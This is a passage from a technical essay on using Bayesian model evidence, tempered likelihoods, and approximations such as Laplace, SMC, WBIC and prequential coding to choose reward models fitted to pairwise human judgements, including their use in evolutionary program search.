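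Wu and Martin also tried replacing the likelihood with a count of wrong classifications. With 400 data points, Syring and Martin's method then reached 96%, but SafeBayes reached only 62%. A developer could similarly count misranked pairs, but could then no longer compute the evidence. The study measured the accuracy of intervals, and a method that gives accurate intervals may not be the best for choosing between models.

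McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that the tempering power has almost no effect on a model's predictions in moderate to large samples, provided that the posterior concentrates around one answer. A wide range of powers then predicts equally well, so there is no clear best choice. The failures that Grünwald and van Ommen found are consistent with this result, because they occurred while the posterior was not concentrated. McLatchie and colleagues also found that the power could still matter with 100 yes-or-no observations. Their theorem concerns predictions, and the choice between two programs can depend on the power even when each program's predictions do not.

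*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) uses a simpler method to choose the power. It simulates data from the fitted model, compares their log-likelihood with that of the real data, and picks the smallest power at which the two are compatible. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that this can't work for ordinary linear regression with standard uninformative priors. The check gives the same result for every power if the noise variance is known, and a result that doesn't depend on the data if it is unknown. The method then typically picks the smallest candidate power, which in Le's simulations made prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from better methods. The proof does not cover logistic models or informative priors, so the method might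 still work for comparisons.

### Correlated labels

Tempering has a clearer justification when judgements are not independent. Suppose a logging error recorded 100 judgements twice, and the developer believes there are 200. B appears to fit better than A by 5.5 nats, but half of that comes from the copies. The real advantage is 2.75 nats, and BIC's penalty for one weight with 100 judgements is 2.3. B's lead after the penalty therefore falls from 2.9 nats (17 to 1) to 0.4 (1.6 to 1).

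The copies also make useless terms look better. A program that adds four useless weights to B would beat B under BIC about once in 32 tries, compared with once in 3,500 if all 200 judgements were independent. We would expect two or three of 80 such programs to win by chance, so a search over programs would probably find one.

Raising the recorded likelihood to the power of one half corrects this case exactly, because it is the square of the right one. The developer has to apply the power before averaging over the parameters. Halving B's lead of 2.9 nats after averaging would give 1.4, which is still too high because the Occam factor also has to reflect the smaller sample.

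Real judgements are rarely exact copies, but one rater's errors often point in the same direction. A rater who likes long answers more than most will favour them in pair after pair. If each rater judges m pairs and the errors in any two of those judgements have a correlation of ρ, then n judgements carry about as much information about the length weight as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With ten raters, 20 pairs each and a correlation of only 0.05, it is 103. That weak correlation does almost as much damage as recording every judgement twice, and it reduces B's lead to about 0.5 nats.

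Spreading the judgments over more raters raises the effective sample size, to 138 if 20 raters judge ten pairs each and to 200 if 200 raters judge one pair each. With only ten raters, it cannot exceed 200, however many pairs they judge.

The correlation may differ between features. Raters might vary widely in their taste for length but agree closely on correctness, so their judgements would contain more information about the correctness weight than about the length weight. Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter. A more detailed solution is to give each rater a separate length preference, drawn from a shared distribution whose width is also a parameter. Every candidate, including A, would need the same treatment. Otherwise, B would receive credit for explaining differences between raters that A could not represent.

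### Biases that raters share

Adding raters does not help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose all raters tend to take length as a sign of quality, so that errors have a correlation of 0.05 across the whole pool and not only within one rater's judgements. The formula then applies with m equal to n, so 200 comparisons are worth about 18 independent ones for judging the true value of length, and no number of comparisons is worth more than 20.

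Model evidence does not detect this, because the bias is a real regularity in the data. If half a nat of B's 5.5-nat advantage is noise and the rest reflects how the raters choose, then 2,000 comparisons would put B ahead of A by about 47 nats under BIC. This would be overwhelming evidence that raters respond to length, but it would not show whether longer answers are better, which depends on what raters want.

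Tempering does not solve the problem either, since it reduces the data's influence without changing which weights fit them best. Raising the likelihood to a low enough power would give A the higher evidence, but only by discarding most of the information in the data, including any about real preferences. Detecting a shared bias requires a different source of judgements, such as raters who see answers edited to equal length or experts who check the answers against a reference.

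### Checks on a set of judgements

A posterior predictive check compares the real judgements with ones simulated from the fitted program. The developer draws weights from the posterior, simulates all 200 choices, and repeats this a few thousand times. The statistic compared should be chosen to detect a specific suspected problem. The share of choices that go against a large gap can reveal label flips, and accuracy on obvious and subtle errors can reveal a mix of easy and hard pairs. Total log-likelihood is riskier, since Le's result shows that a check based on it can be completely uninformative.

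The developer can check for differences between raters by counting how often each one picks the longer answer. If ten raters share the same tastes and each judge 20 randomly assigned pairs, these counts should have a standard deviation of about 2.2. A correlation of 0.05 between choices by the same rater would raise it to 3.1. With only ten raters, a test at the usual 5% level would detect this a little less than half the time, so passing the check is only weak evidence that the raters share the same tastes.

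Resampling whole raters is a more direct test of the Bayes factor. The developer draws ten raters at random with replacement, keeps all the judgements of each rater drawn, refits A and B, and recalculates B's lead. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 human subjects in a study of how brain regions process speech in the same way. In the original analysis, the probability of one hypothesis about where the signal enters rounded to 1.00. In a noticeable share of the resamples, a rival hypothesis won just as conclusively. In a second example, they resampled blocks of time in economic data and compared nine models. A single model received more than 99% of the probability in 35% of the resamples, but five different models won in this way.

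Even if the 200 judgements were independent, B's lead would have a standard error of about 3.3 nats, which is larger than the lead. B's length weight is 3.3 standard errors from zero, and half the square of 3.3 gives its 5.5-nat advantage in fit. Moving the weight by one standard error would change that advantage to 2.6 or 9.2 nats. If resampling raters gives a much larger standard error for the lead, their judgements are probably correlated. For instance, a standard error of 4.6 nats would suggest an effective sample size of about 100, and so raising the likelihood to a power of about one half, although ten raters give only a rough estimate.

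The developer can also recalculate the ranking with the likelihood raised to each of a range of powers. For the figures below, the log-likelihood is multiplied by each power, and BIC's penalty uses the reduced sample size.

| Power | B's lead over A (nats) | B's lead over C (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | 6.7 |

B beats C by a wide margin at every power in the table, so correlated judgements are unlikely to be the reason for rejecting C's extra terms. B's lead over A disappears at a power of about 0.4. A developer who can't rule out that much correlation can't confidently choose between A and B, and would learn more from new raters than from more judgements by the same ten.

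## Computing the evidence for reward models

The comparisons of A, B and C have mostly relied on BIC, which needs only a fitted program and a count of its parameters. A more accurate estimate requires evaluating the integral itself, which is easy for a program with two weights and very hard for a neural network with billions.

### Short programs

The Laplace approximation usually works well for programs A and B, because their scores are weighted sums and the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of such scores has a single peak. Program C is harder to approximate if the search also fits a threshold, such as the 300 in "longer than 300 words". The likelihood then jumps whenever the threshold passes the length of an answer in the data and is flat in between, so the Laplace formula has no curvature to use. A fitted flip rate can also add peaks, because the program can fit different groups of judgements,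 with the rest counted as mistakes.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It starts with perhaps 1,000 random draws of the model's weights from the prior, called particles, and introduces the likelihood gradually by raising it to a power that grows from 0 to 1. At each step, it weights every particle by the likelihood raised to the increase in the power. The average of these particle weights estimates the factor by which the integral changes in that step. SMC then copies particles with high weights, drops those with low weights, and moves each remaining particle with a few random updates that leave the current distribution unchanged. The product of the averages over all steps estimates the evidence.

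One SMC run can also supply the fractional Bayes factor, which divides the evidence by the same integral with the likelihood raised to a small power b, as long as the developer includes b among the powers the run steps through. For the rater who picked the longer answer in 150 of 200 pairs, with a uniform prior and b = 0.071, the log of the integral is −9.24 at b and −115.04 at a power of 1, which gives a score of −105.80. The Laplace formula gives −105.84. SMC has no advantage here, since its random error could easily exceed the 0.04 nats between the two scores.

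*Comparing Methods for Estimating Marginal Likelihood in Symbolic Regression* (Leser, Bomarito and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on harder cases. For the formula θ² + θ³, whose likelihood has more than one peak, Laplace was very consistent when the optimiser found the highest peak and biased when it stopped at a lower one. For a formula with two squared parameters, the plausible parameter values formed a ring. Laplace approximated the ring with a bell curve that touched it at one point, and gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so rerunning the calculation would not have revealed the error. SMC was more accurate in both cases, although its estimates varied more between runs.

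Leser and colleagues then compared the two methods on 43 formulas that Operon, a genetic programming system, had evolved on physics benchmarks. The two sets of estimates were correlated but different, and they conclude that the differences could lead a search to select different expressions. For one formula with four parameters, the posterior was curved and had multiple peaks. Laplace was the less consistent method for that formula because its estimate depended on where the optimiser started.

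Operon's fitted constants were usually close to the best ones that SMC found. Leser and colleagues suspect that selection explains this. If the optimiser gets stuck at a poor local optimum, the formula scores badly and the search discards it, so the surviving formulas are mostly ones the optimiser happened to fit well. A search over reward programs could lose good candidates in the same way, and the final results would not show it.

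Using SMC for everything would take a lot of computation. With 1,000 particles, 20 steps and five moves per step, it evaluates the likelihood 100,000 times for each program. Leser and colleagues recommend Laplace for most comparisons and SMC only where the extra accuracy could matter. A program with fitted thresholds should probably be scored with SMC even when its Laplace score is far from the other programs' scores, because its Laplace score may be badly wrong.

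### Gaussian-process reward functions

A developer who doesn't want to commit to a formula can use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two answers are correlated, based on how similar the answers are. The kernel's length scale sets how far apart two answers must be before their rewards become nearly independent. A shorter length scale allows wigglier reward functions, so the length scale controls complexity much as the number of terms does in a program.

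The evidence can be used to set the length scale. Suppose answers P and Q are almost the same length, R is much shorter, and a rater who makes no mistakes prefers both P and Q to R. Under a very short length scale, the three rewards are independent, so R is the lowest with probability 1/3. Under a long one, P and Q have nearly equal rewards, so the probability is 1/2. The evidence therefore favours the long length scale by a factor of 1.5, or about 3,300 if the rater shows the same pattern of preferences on 20 unrelated questions. But if the rater prefers P to R and R to Q, the probability of that ranking is 1/6 under the short length scale and almost zero under the long one.

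Benavoli and Azzimonti set the length scale by maximising the evidence. For a rater who makes no mistakes, the likelihood is 1 if a reward function agrees with every choice and 0 otherwise, so it has no curvature that Laplace's approximation can use. They replace this step with a smooth curve before applying the approximation. The kernel's other main parameter, the typical size of the rewards, has no effect on the evidence for such a rater, because multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the choices, so they fix it at 1. If the rater does make mistakes, a developer can fit the size of the rewards only after fixing the size of the errors, as with the temperature in a Bradley-Terry model.

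In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from people who compared pairs of a robot's mini-golf shots. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the team set the reward to zero at one arbitrary point. They used the Laplace approximation for the posterior because it was faster than expectation propagation, a more accurate method that replaces the likelihood of each comparison with a Gaussian, one at a time.

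The closest precedent for using the evidence on reward functions is older. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, infer a reward from demonstrations, treating each action the demonstrator took as preferred to every action the demonstrator could have taken instead. The probability of each preference is a probit function of the difference in the two actions' long-run value. They then choose the kernel and noise settings, θ, that maximise a Laplace estimate of the evidence:

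ln p(D | θ) ≈ −U(r̂) − ½ ln det(I + KΠ)

Here r̂ is the most probable reward function, and −U(r̂) is its log-likelihood minus a penalty for deviating from the prior. K is the prior covariance of the rewards, and Π measures how tightly the data constrain them. The last term is the complexity penalty. For a single weight, KΠ is the ratio r of the data's information to the prior's, and the penalty is ½ ln(1 + r), as it was for program B.

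In a simulated grid world, Qiao and Beling trained policies on the learned rewards and tested them on 1,000 new problems. The policies reached the demonstrator's goal more often than those from an earlier method that assumed a linear reward, especially with few demonstrations. In a second test, a car had to rock its way out of a valley. Seeing the demonstrator's behaviour in 60 of 120 states was enough to learn a reward that worked about as well as the true one.

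This shows that the method can work, but not that it works because of the evidence. The comparison changed the form of the reward, the prior and the likelihood together, and no version chose θ another way, such as on held-out data. The likelihood also overcounts the data, because it treats one choice among five actions as four independent comparisons. If all five actions were equally good, the choice would have probability 1/5, a log loss of 1.6 nats, but the four comparisons give 2.8 nats. The penalty per parameter is then too small relative to the apparent gain in fit, which matters because five actions give 11 settings to tune (two kernel settings per action and one noise level). The demonstrators were also simulated.

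Computation limits Gaussian processes to fairly small data sets. In the formulation of Bıyık and colleagues, 200 comparisons require a 400 × 400 matrix, which is easy to handle. But computation time grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons take about 1,000 times as long. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe approximations that summarise the function at a limited number of points, so that time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. These methods replace the evidence with a lower bound or another approximation, which adds its own error.

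### Curvature in neural reward models

The Laplace formula is hard to apply to a neural network because it uses a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for each weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need a matrix with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. *laplax* (2025), which describes software for the Laplace approximation, notes that the calculation is practical only if the estimated matrix has a convenient structure.

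Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product UV of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to the roughly 6 million LoRA parameters of the language model LlaMA2-7B. They call this method Laplace-LoRA.

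Even 6 million parameters give a matrix with 36 trillion entries, so they use a Kronecker-factored approximation. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. One summarises the layer's inputs, and the other summarises how sensitive the predictions are to the layer's outputs. The eigenvalues of these smaller matrices then give the determinant.

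Yang and colleagues train the adapter as usual, compute this curvature, and choose the prior precision (one over the square of the prior width) that maximises the Laplace evidence on the training data, so they need no validation set. On a small set of two-choice questions, the ordinary adapter had a log-loss of 3.15 nats per question, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing, because it was very confident in its wrong answers. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 31.2 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. Applying Laplace only to the last layer left that gap at 22.8 points. The full method used 1–5% more memory and took 2–14% more time, but the team computed the curvature ten times during training, and once would be enough.

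A neural reward model can use the same calculation with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. But these results are little evidence that the estimate is accurate enough to choose between reward models. Laplace-LoRA uses the evidence to set one prior width for the whole adapter, so an error of 50 nats would not affect the choice if it were the same at every width. Two reward models with different architectures could easily have different errors, and a difference of a few nats between those errors would reverse a close ranking.

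Simpler approximations to the curvature make this worse. A diagonal approximation keeps one number per parameter and ignores all correlations, and Yang and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve calibration. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) takes the determinant from a posterior that treats every weight as independent. If two weights have a true posterior correlation of 0.9, this assumption makes their combined penalty 0.83 nats too large. A thousand such pairs would add 830 nats, and the excess would be larger for a network with more redundant weights.

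### The variational lower bound

Variational methods avoid second derivatives by training an approximate posterior q directly. They maximise a lower bound on the log evidence, of the same kind as the one that Li and colleagues derived for rubrics:

ln p(D | M) ≥ average log-likelihood under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The bound is too low by exactly KL(q ‖ posterior), the divergence of the approximate posterior from the true one. For the two correlated weights, the best q that treats them as independent gives a bound that is too low by the same 0.83 nats. A developer can't normally measure this gap, and it differs between candidates, so a reward model whose bound is 2 nats higher than another's may still have lower evidence. A q with one peak also misses any other peaks in the posterior, as Laplace does, which lowers the bound by 0.69 nats when there are two identical, well-separated peaks.

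Recent versions run on fairly large models. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, describe a probabilistic adapter that adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes about 1.2 times the resources to train that ordinary LoRA does. They tested it on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and report reductions in calibration error of up to 84%.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including Laplace-LoRA and two that maximise the variational bound, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Temperature scaling, which only divides the model's outputs by one number fitted on held-out data, was often competitive on the usual benchmarks. The differences between methods also shrank as the training set grew. A team that only wants well-calibrated probabilities may therefore not need a Bayesian method. However, temperature scaling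 does not estimate the model evidence, and good calibration does not show that a bound is close to the true evidence.

### Parameters the data can't determine

LoRA's parameters are also redundant. If M is any invertible 8 × 8 matrix, replacing U with UM and V with M⁻¹V leaves the product UV unchanged, so each adapted weight matrix has 64 directions in which the parameters can move without changing any prediction. A Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction penalizes movement in some of these directions, but not in the 28 that are rotations. The exact posterior is flat in those 28, so its Hessian has a determinant of zero and the Laplace formula gives infinite evidence. Laplace-LoRA gets a finite answer because it uses an approximate Hessian that is always positive definite and treats U and V as separate layers. This approximation can't represent a direction that changes both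 together.

Models with such flat directions are called singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the large-sample evidence for them:

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | w₀, M) − λ ln n + (m − 1) ln ln n

Here w₀ is a parameter setting as close as possible to the true process, and m is a whole number, usually small. The learning coefficient λ takes the place of half the parameter count in BIC. The two are equal in an ordinary model, but λ is smaller in a singular one, so BIC penalizes singular models too heavily.

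The coefficient measures how quickly the set of plausible parameters shrinks as data accumulate. With n judgements, the plausible settings are roughly those whose average loss is within 1/n of the minimum. For one ordinary weight, they cover a range proportional to 1/√n, which gives the usual penalty of ½ ln n. If a search rewrites program B so that its length weight is the product of two fitted numbers, the plausible pairs form a thin band along a curve. More data make the band narrower but not shorter, so the penalty for the two numbers together is still ½ ln n, or 2.65 nats for 200 comparisons. BIC's penalty for them is 5.3 nats, which reduces B's lead over A from 2.9 nats to 0.2 even though the program can make the same predictions as before.

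Watanabe's example is a small network with three parameters and λ = 3/4, half of BIC's value. The difference can be much larger in a large network. With 6 million adapter parameters and 100,000 comparisons, BIC's penalty is about 35 million nats. Guessing every comparison gives a total log loss of only 69,000 nats, so any adapter of this size would score worse than guessing under BIC, however well it predicted. For the adapter to have higher evidence than guessing, λ would have to be below about 6,000, and lower still if its predictions were imperfect. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes a large sample and here there are 60 times as many parameters as comparisons.

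In general λ depends on the unknown true process, but Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, can be computed without knowing that process. The log evidence equals the average log-likelihood under a posterior whose likelihood has been raised to a particular power, and Watanabe proves that this power approaches 1/ln n. A developer can therefore sample from one tempered posterior, instead of the whole series that SMC uses, and average the log-likelihood. For the rater with 150 choices out of 200, the power is 0.19 and WBIC gives −115.03, compared with the exact log evidence of −115.04. For singular models, the expansions in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) show that WBIC matches the λ ln n term but not the ln ln n term, which is 1.7 nats for 200 comparisons if m is 2.

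In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated a local version of λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They took small random steps around the trained weights, staying close to them, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, which implies a low λ. As a check, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear over a wide range of training checkpoints (R² = 0.98).

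The check supports the estimates as a relative measure of complexity, but it can't confirm their absolute size because nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. Computing the evidence requires more precise estimates. If λ is 1,000 and the estimate is 10% too high, the log evidence for 100,000 comparisons is wrong by 1,150 nats. The estimate also covers only the neighbourhood of one trained solution.

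### Prequential coding

Like the evidence, prequential coding scores how well each judgement is predicted from the earlier ones, but it uses an ordinary training algorithm instead of Bayesian updating. It therefore needs no curvature, parameter count or learning coefficient. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines it for fine-tuning. The model predicts each batch of labels before training on it, and the sum of the losses on these predictions is the code length. Most training runs already record these losses during the first pass through the data, so the calculation takes almost no extra compute. Losses from later passes are excluded because the model has already seen the labels.

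A model may learn slowly from one pass of small updates, and its code length then includes the optimiser's inefficiency. A developer can instead retrain the model to convergence before each prediction. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that doing this exactly would mean training from scratch for every new example, and uses blocks of examples instead. Splitting 200 comparisons into blocks of 20, 20, 40 and 120 reduces the number of training runs from 199 to three. But the model doesn't learn while it predicts a block. For a rater who picks the longer answer 75% of the time, this adds about 2 nats on average to the code for a single fitted rate. That is most of B's lead over A, so every candidate needs the same blocks.

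*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the gap between the prequential code length and the code length of the final fitted model the regret. With exact Bayesian prediction, the regret is the Occam penalty. For a neural reward model, it includes everything that slows learning. For example, if fine-tuning adds a new output layer with random weights, the first batches may take more bits to encode than they would with guessing, regardless of what the model has already learned about good answers.

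The code length therefore measures a reward model together with its initial weights, optimiser and learning rate. Donoway and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their definition. The code length is a reasonable basis for choosing between two neural reward models if the developer will train the final version the same way. It is less suitable for comparing a neural model with a short program, because a badly chosen learning rate would make the neural model look too complex. It also does not bound the Bayesian evidence, because a model trained with a good optimiser may predict a particular data set better than an average over a poor prior.

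Donoway and colleagues also define the excess description length, which is the full code length minus the final model's average test loss multiplied by the number of training examples. If 10,000 comparisons take 6,300 nats to encode in the first pass and the final test loss is 0.60 nats, the excess is 300 nats. They interpret it as the amount of general information the model learned from the labels. It should not replace the full code length when ranking candidates, because it is near zero both for a model trained on random labels, which learns nothing general, and for a model that already predicts the raters perfectly, which has nothing left to learn.

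Unlike the exact evidence, the prequential code length depends on the order of the data. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order for every candidate or averaging over several orders. Using several orders also shows how much one candidate's lead over another depends on the order, though each requires another training run.

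## Using the evidence in evolutionary search

An evolutionary search can use a score as a fitness function, to choose which programs survive each generation and become parents of the next. It can also follow some other rule during the search and use the score only as a final selector, to pick a winner from the programs it has produced. Most experiments on these two uses come from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data, and their results conflict.

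### Evidence as the fitness function

Bomarito, Leser and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection for Reducing Bloat and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas to fit 20 points from the curve 2 sin(x) + 3 with added noise. They allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the search could never find the sine itself but could nearly always fit the points a little better with a longer polynomial. They generated 50 data sets at each of seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 1, and ran each search for 1,000 generations with a population of 120.

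The experiment compared four algorithms, one for each combination of two fitness measures and two selection rules. The fitness was either the root-mean-square error on the training points or the score q from the fractional Bayes factor, estimated with SMC. Both selection rules were forms of crowding, in which a new program competes for a place only with a similar parent. The fitter of the two always survives under deterministic crowding but is only more likely to survive under probabilistic crowding.

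With q as fitness, a program survives probabilistic crowding with probability B/(B + 1), where B is its Bayes factor against its rival. This is the logistic function of its lead in log evidence, so a lead of 1 nat gives a 73% chance of survival and a lead of 3 nats gives 95%. Selection on error is much weaker under the same rule, since a program with 10% less error than its rival survives only 53% of the time. The comparison under deterministic crowding is therefore the cleanest test of the evidence, as the fitter program always survives there, however small its lead.

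At a noise level of 0.5, both error-based searches kept adding parameters until the end. In the evidence-based searches, the number of parameters stabilized, and the programs became slightly shorter after an early peak in length. Bomarito and colleagues then tested the programs on 1,000 new points. Under deterministic crowding, performance on these points improved at first and then got steadily worse for the error-based search, while it levelled off for the evidence-based search. A developer would need held-out data to know when to stop the error-based search, but could leave the evidence-based search running.

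Combining evidence with probabilistic crowding gave the best results on new data across the noisy data sets, and the search chose simpler programs when the noise was greater. Both error-based searches did better on data without noise, which is unsurprising because a closer fit there is usually a real improvement and a complexity penalty mostly hinders the search. Human judgements always contain some noise, so this exception matters little for reward models.

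### Evidence as the final selector

In May 2026, Kronberger and colleagues compared the two uses in the same tests that showed the value of a structure term. The tests covered 16 synthetic and 18 real problems, with 100 runs on each. In the main experiment, the search had two objectives, a high likelihood and a short program. It favoured programs on the Pareto front, those that no other program beats on one objective without being worse on the other. The front holds roughly the best-fitting program found at each length. Each criterion then picked one program from the same front.

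Selecting by description length gave a program with lower test error than selecting by AIC in 89.7% of the 3,400 pairings. It beat plain BIC in 71.2% of pairings and tied in 4.3%. BIC with a structure term did about as well as description length, and the two led to the same program 42% of the time.

In another experiment, they used each criterion directly as the fitness in an ordinary single-objective search. The table gives the estimated probability that using description length after the two-objective search led to lower test error than each alternative. These estimates come from a Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons.

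| Criterion | As final selector | As fitness |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 88.8% | 79.5% |
| BIC | 73.0% | 61.8% |
| BIC with structure term | 51.8% | 78.3% |
| Fractional Bayes factor with structure term | 51.7% | 77.4% |
| Description length | (same method) | 76.0% |

The criteria with a structure term worked well for selecting the final program but badly as fitness functions. Searches that used them as fitness converged early on short programs that underfitted the data. On the synthetic problem Ripple, the median R² on test data was 0.9998 when description length was used to select from the front and 0.89 when it was the fitness function. On RatPol2d, another synthetic problem, the figures were 0.97 and −1.41. Using description length as the fitness function gave better results on a few small real data sets, where short formulas were probably enough.

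AIC and plain BIC show the opposite pattern, doing better as fitness than as final selector, though the comparison is indirect. On one synthetic problem with 100 observations, BIC had a median test R² of 0.72 as final selector and 0.95 as fitness. This is probably because the two-objective search looks for the best fit at every length, which fills the front with programs that fit noise, and plain BIC has no penalty for structure that would reject them. As fitness, BIC discourages extra parameters throughout the search, although it still overfitted several data sets.

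When Kronberger and colleagues replaced program length with the description-length penalty as the second objective, the chosen program had a shorter description length in about 89% of comparisons, but its test error was no better. The structure-penalised criteria also tended to pick programs slightly shorter than the best one on the front. This bias was strongest with 50 or 100 observations, about as much data as a small team might collect from raters.

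These criteria do not always have an advantage. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, compared five criteria on 20 real data sets and found that none was reliable across all of them. Criteria that stressed accuracy often overfitted, and those that stressed simplicity could underfit. However, they measured how well each criterion ranked all the candidates, and a criterion can rank mediocre programs badly but still select a good one. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, suggest two further reasons why the results differed: the assumed likelihood may not have suited the real data, and the candidates came from a different process.

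### Why fitness worked in 2022 and failed in 2026

Bomarito and colleagues gave every program form the same prior probability, so an extra symbol was penalized only if it added a parameter. For 20 observations, the large-sample formula for the fractional Bayes factor requires an extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood by about 1 nat, roughly the same threshold as AIC's.

The 2026 version was much stricter. For example, suppose a program has ten symbols, five of them distinct, and is fitted to 100 observations. Adding an input the program already uses, with a new weight, takes three more symbols: a plus sign, a multiplication sign and the input. These add 4.8 nats to the structure penalty and the parameter adds about 2.0, so the new term has to raise the log-likelihood by about 7.6 nats. A useful term that takes two edits to build is even harder to add, because the search has to accept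 the penalty for the first edit before that edit brings any benefit.

The selection rules made this worse. In the single-objective search, the better-scoring of two randomly drawn programs always became a parent. The best program could fill a population of 1,000 in about 13 generations if crossover and mutation left its copies unchanged. Crowding slows this takeover because each new program competes only with a similar parent. Under probabilistic crowding, a program that is 3 nats behind its parent still survives 5% of the time, which gives the search a chance to complete a two-step improvement. A Pareto front also protects unfinished programs, since a longer program can stay as long as no shorter one fits equally well.

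Neither study varied the structure penalty and the selection rule separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The results for plain BIC suggest that the structure penalty matters more. All five criteria were tested with the same competitive selection, and BIC, which has no structure term, did the least badly as a fitness function.

The 2022 problem was also easy, with one input and a smooth curve. In *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, Bomarito and Leser (2025) tried harder problems, using 12 physics formulas with three to eight inputs, 500 noisy training points and a population of 2,000. They again used the fractional score without a structure penalty. Under deterministic crowding, replacing squared error with this score helped only modestly, and the search still overfitted on most problems.

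Their new method did better, overfitting on five of the 12. It applies SMC to whole programs instead of to the weights of one program, so selection starts weak and grows stronger as the power on the evidence rises. An offspring can replace its parent even if its evidence is lower, with a probability that depends on the difference. Bomarito and Leser suspect that the gradual strengthening of selection and the probabilistic replacement explain most of the improvement, but they did not test the two separately.

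These results support a search for reward programs that keeps good candidates at many lengths and applies a structure-penalised criterion only at the end. This also saves computation, because the developer has to compute the full criterion only for programs on the final front.

### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose a search adds one weighted feature to program A, chosen from 10,000 features that have nothing to do with the raters' judgements, such as counts of particular words. The average gain is only half a nat, but we would expect one of the 10,000 to gain at least 7.6 nats by chance. With 200 comparisons, the BIC penalty for the weight is only 2.65 nats, because it is calculated as if the developer had chosen the winning feature in advance.

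A structure prior can correct this. If the prior gives each of the 10,000 features equal probability, each feature added to the program lowers its score by a further ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The table shows how many useless features would still improve the program's score.

| Useless features tried | Gain that one is expected to reach (nats) | Expected to pass BIC | Expected to pass BIC and the symbol penalty | Expected to pass BIC and an equal prior |
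|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 210 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The symbol penalty, k ln n, is 5.5 nats for adding a weighted feature to A. This is more than enough for 80 features, but it doesn't increase with the number available. With 10,000 features and independent errors, the chance that at least one useless feature passed would be about 40%. The penalty from the equal prior grows with the number of features, which keeps the expected number of false winners near 0.01.

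Penalizing the number of features tried delays the recognition of real ones, but the delay is moderate because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. If length really contributes about 5 nats per 200 comparisons, BIC accepts it after about 65 comparisons when the developer considers no other feature, and after about 470 when the developer picks it from 10,000 features.

The same protection applies to whole programs. Suppose that program B, with its parameter prior, describes the raters correctly, and that a developer has fixed N rival programs in advance. Averaged over the data sets that B would produce, each rival's Bayes factor against B is 1:

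Σ p(D | B) × p(D | rival) / p(D | B) = Σ p(D | rival) = 1

A Bayes factor is never negative, so if it averages 1, it exceeds 20N with probability at most 1/(20N). The chance that any of the N rivals exceeds 20N is therefore at most 1 in 20. Subtracting ln N from each rival's log Bayes factor against B thus leaves at most a 5% chance that a wrong program leads B by 3 nats or more. The bound holds even when the rivals resemble one another, but it requires the exact evidence and a correct likelihood.

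A penalty based on the number of candidate programs requires that the candidates do not depend on the data. A language model that reads the scores of earlier programs before writing new ones breaks this condition, because later programs can build on earlier ones that scored well by chance. Counting only the programs the model wrote then makes the penalty too small. The developer can instead use a prior fixed before the search, such as the probability a language model assigns to each program when it has seen no ratings or scores.

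The model could instead write all the candidates independently from the task description. This may reduce quality less than it seems. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one step of evolutionary search uses about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed invalid winners, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and 23–28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. None of the five tasks involved predicting human judgements.

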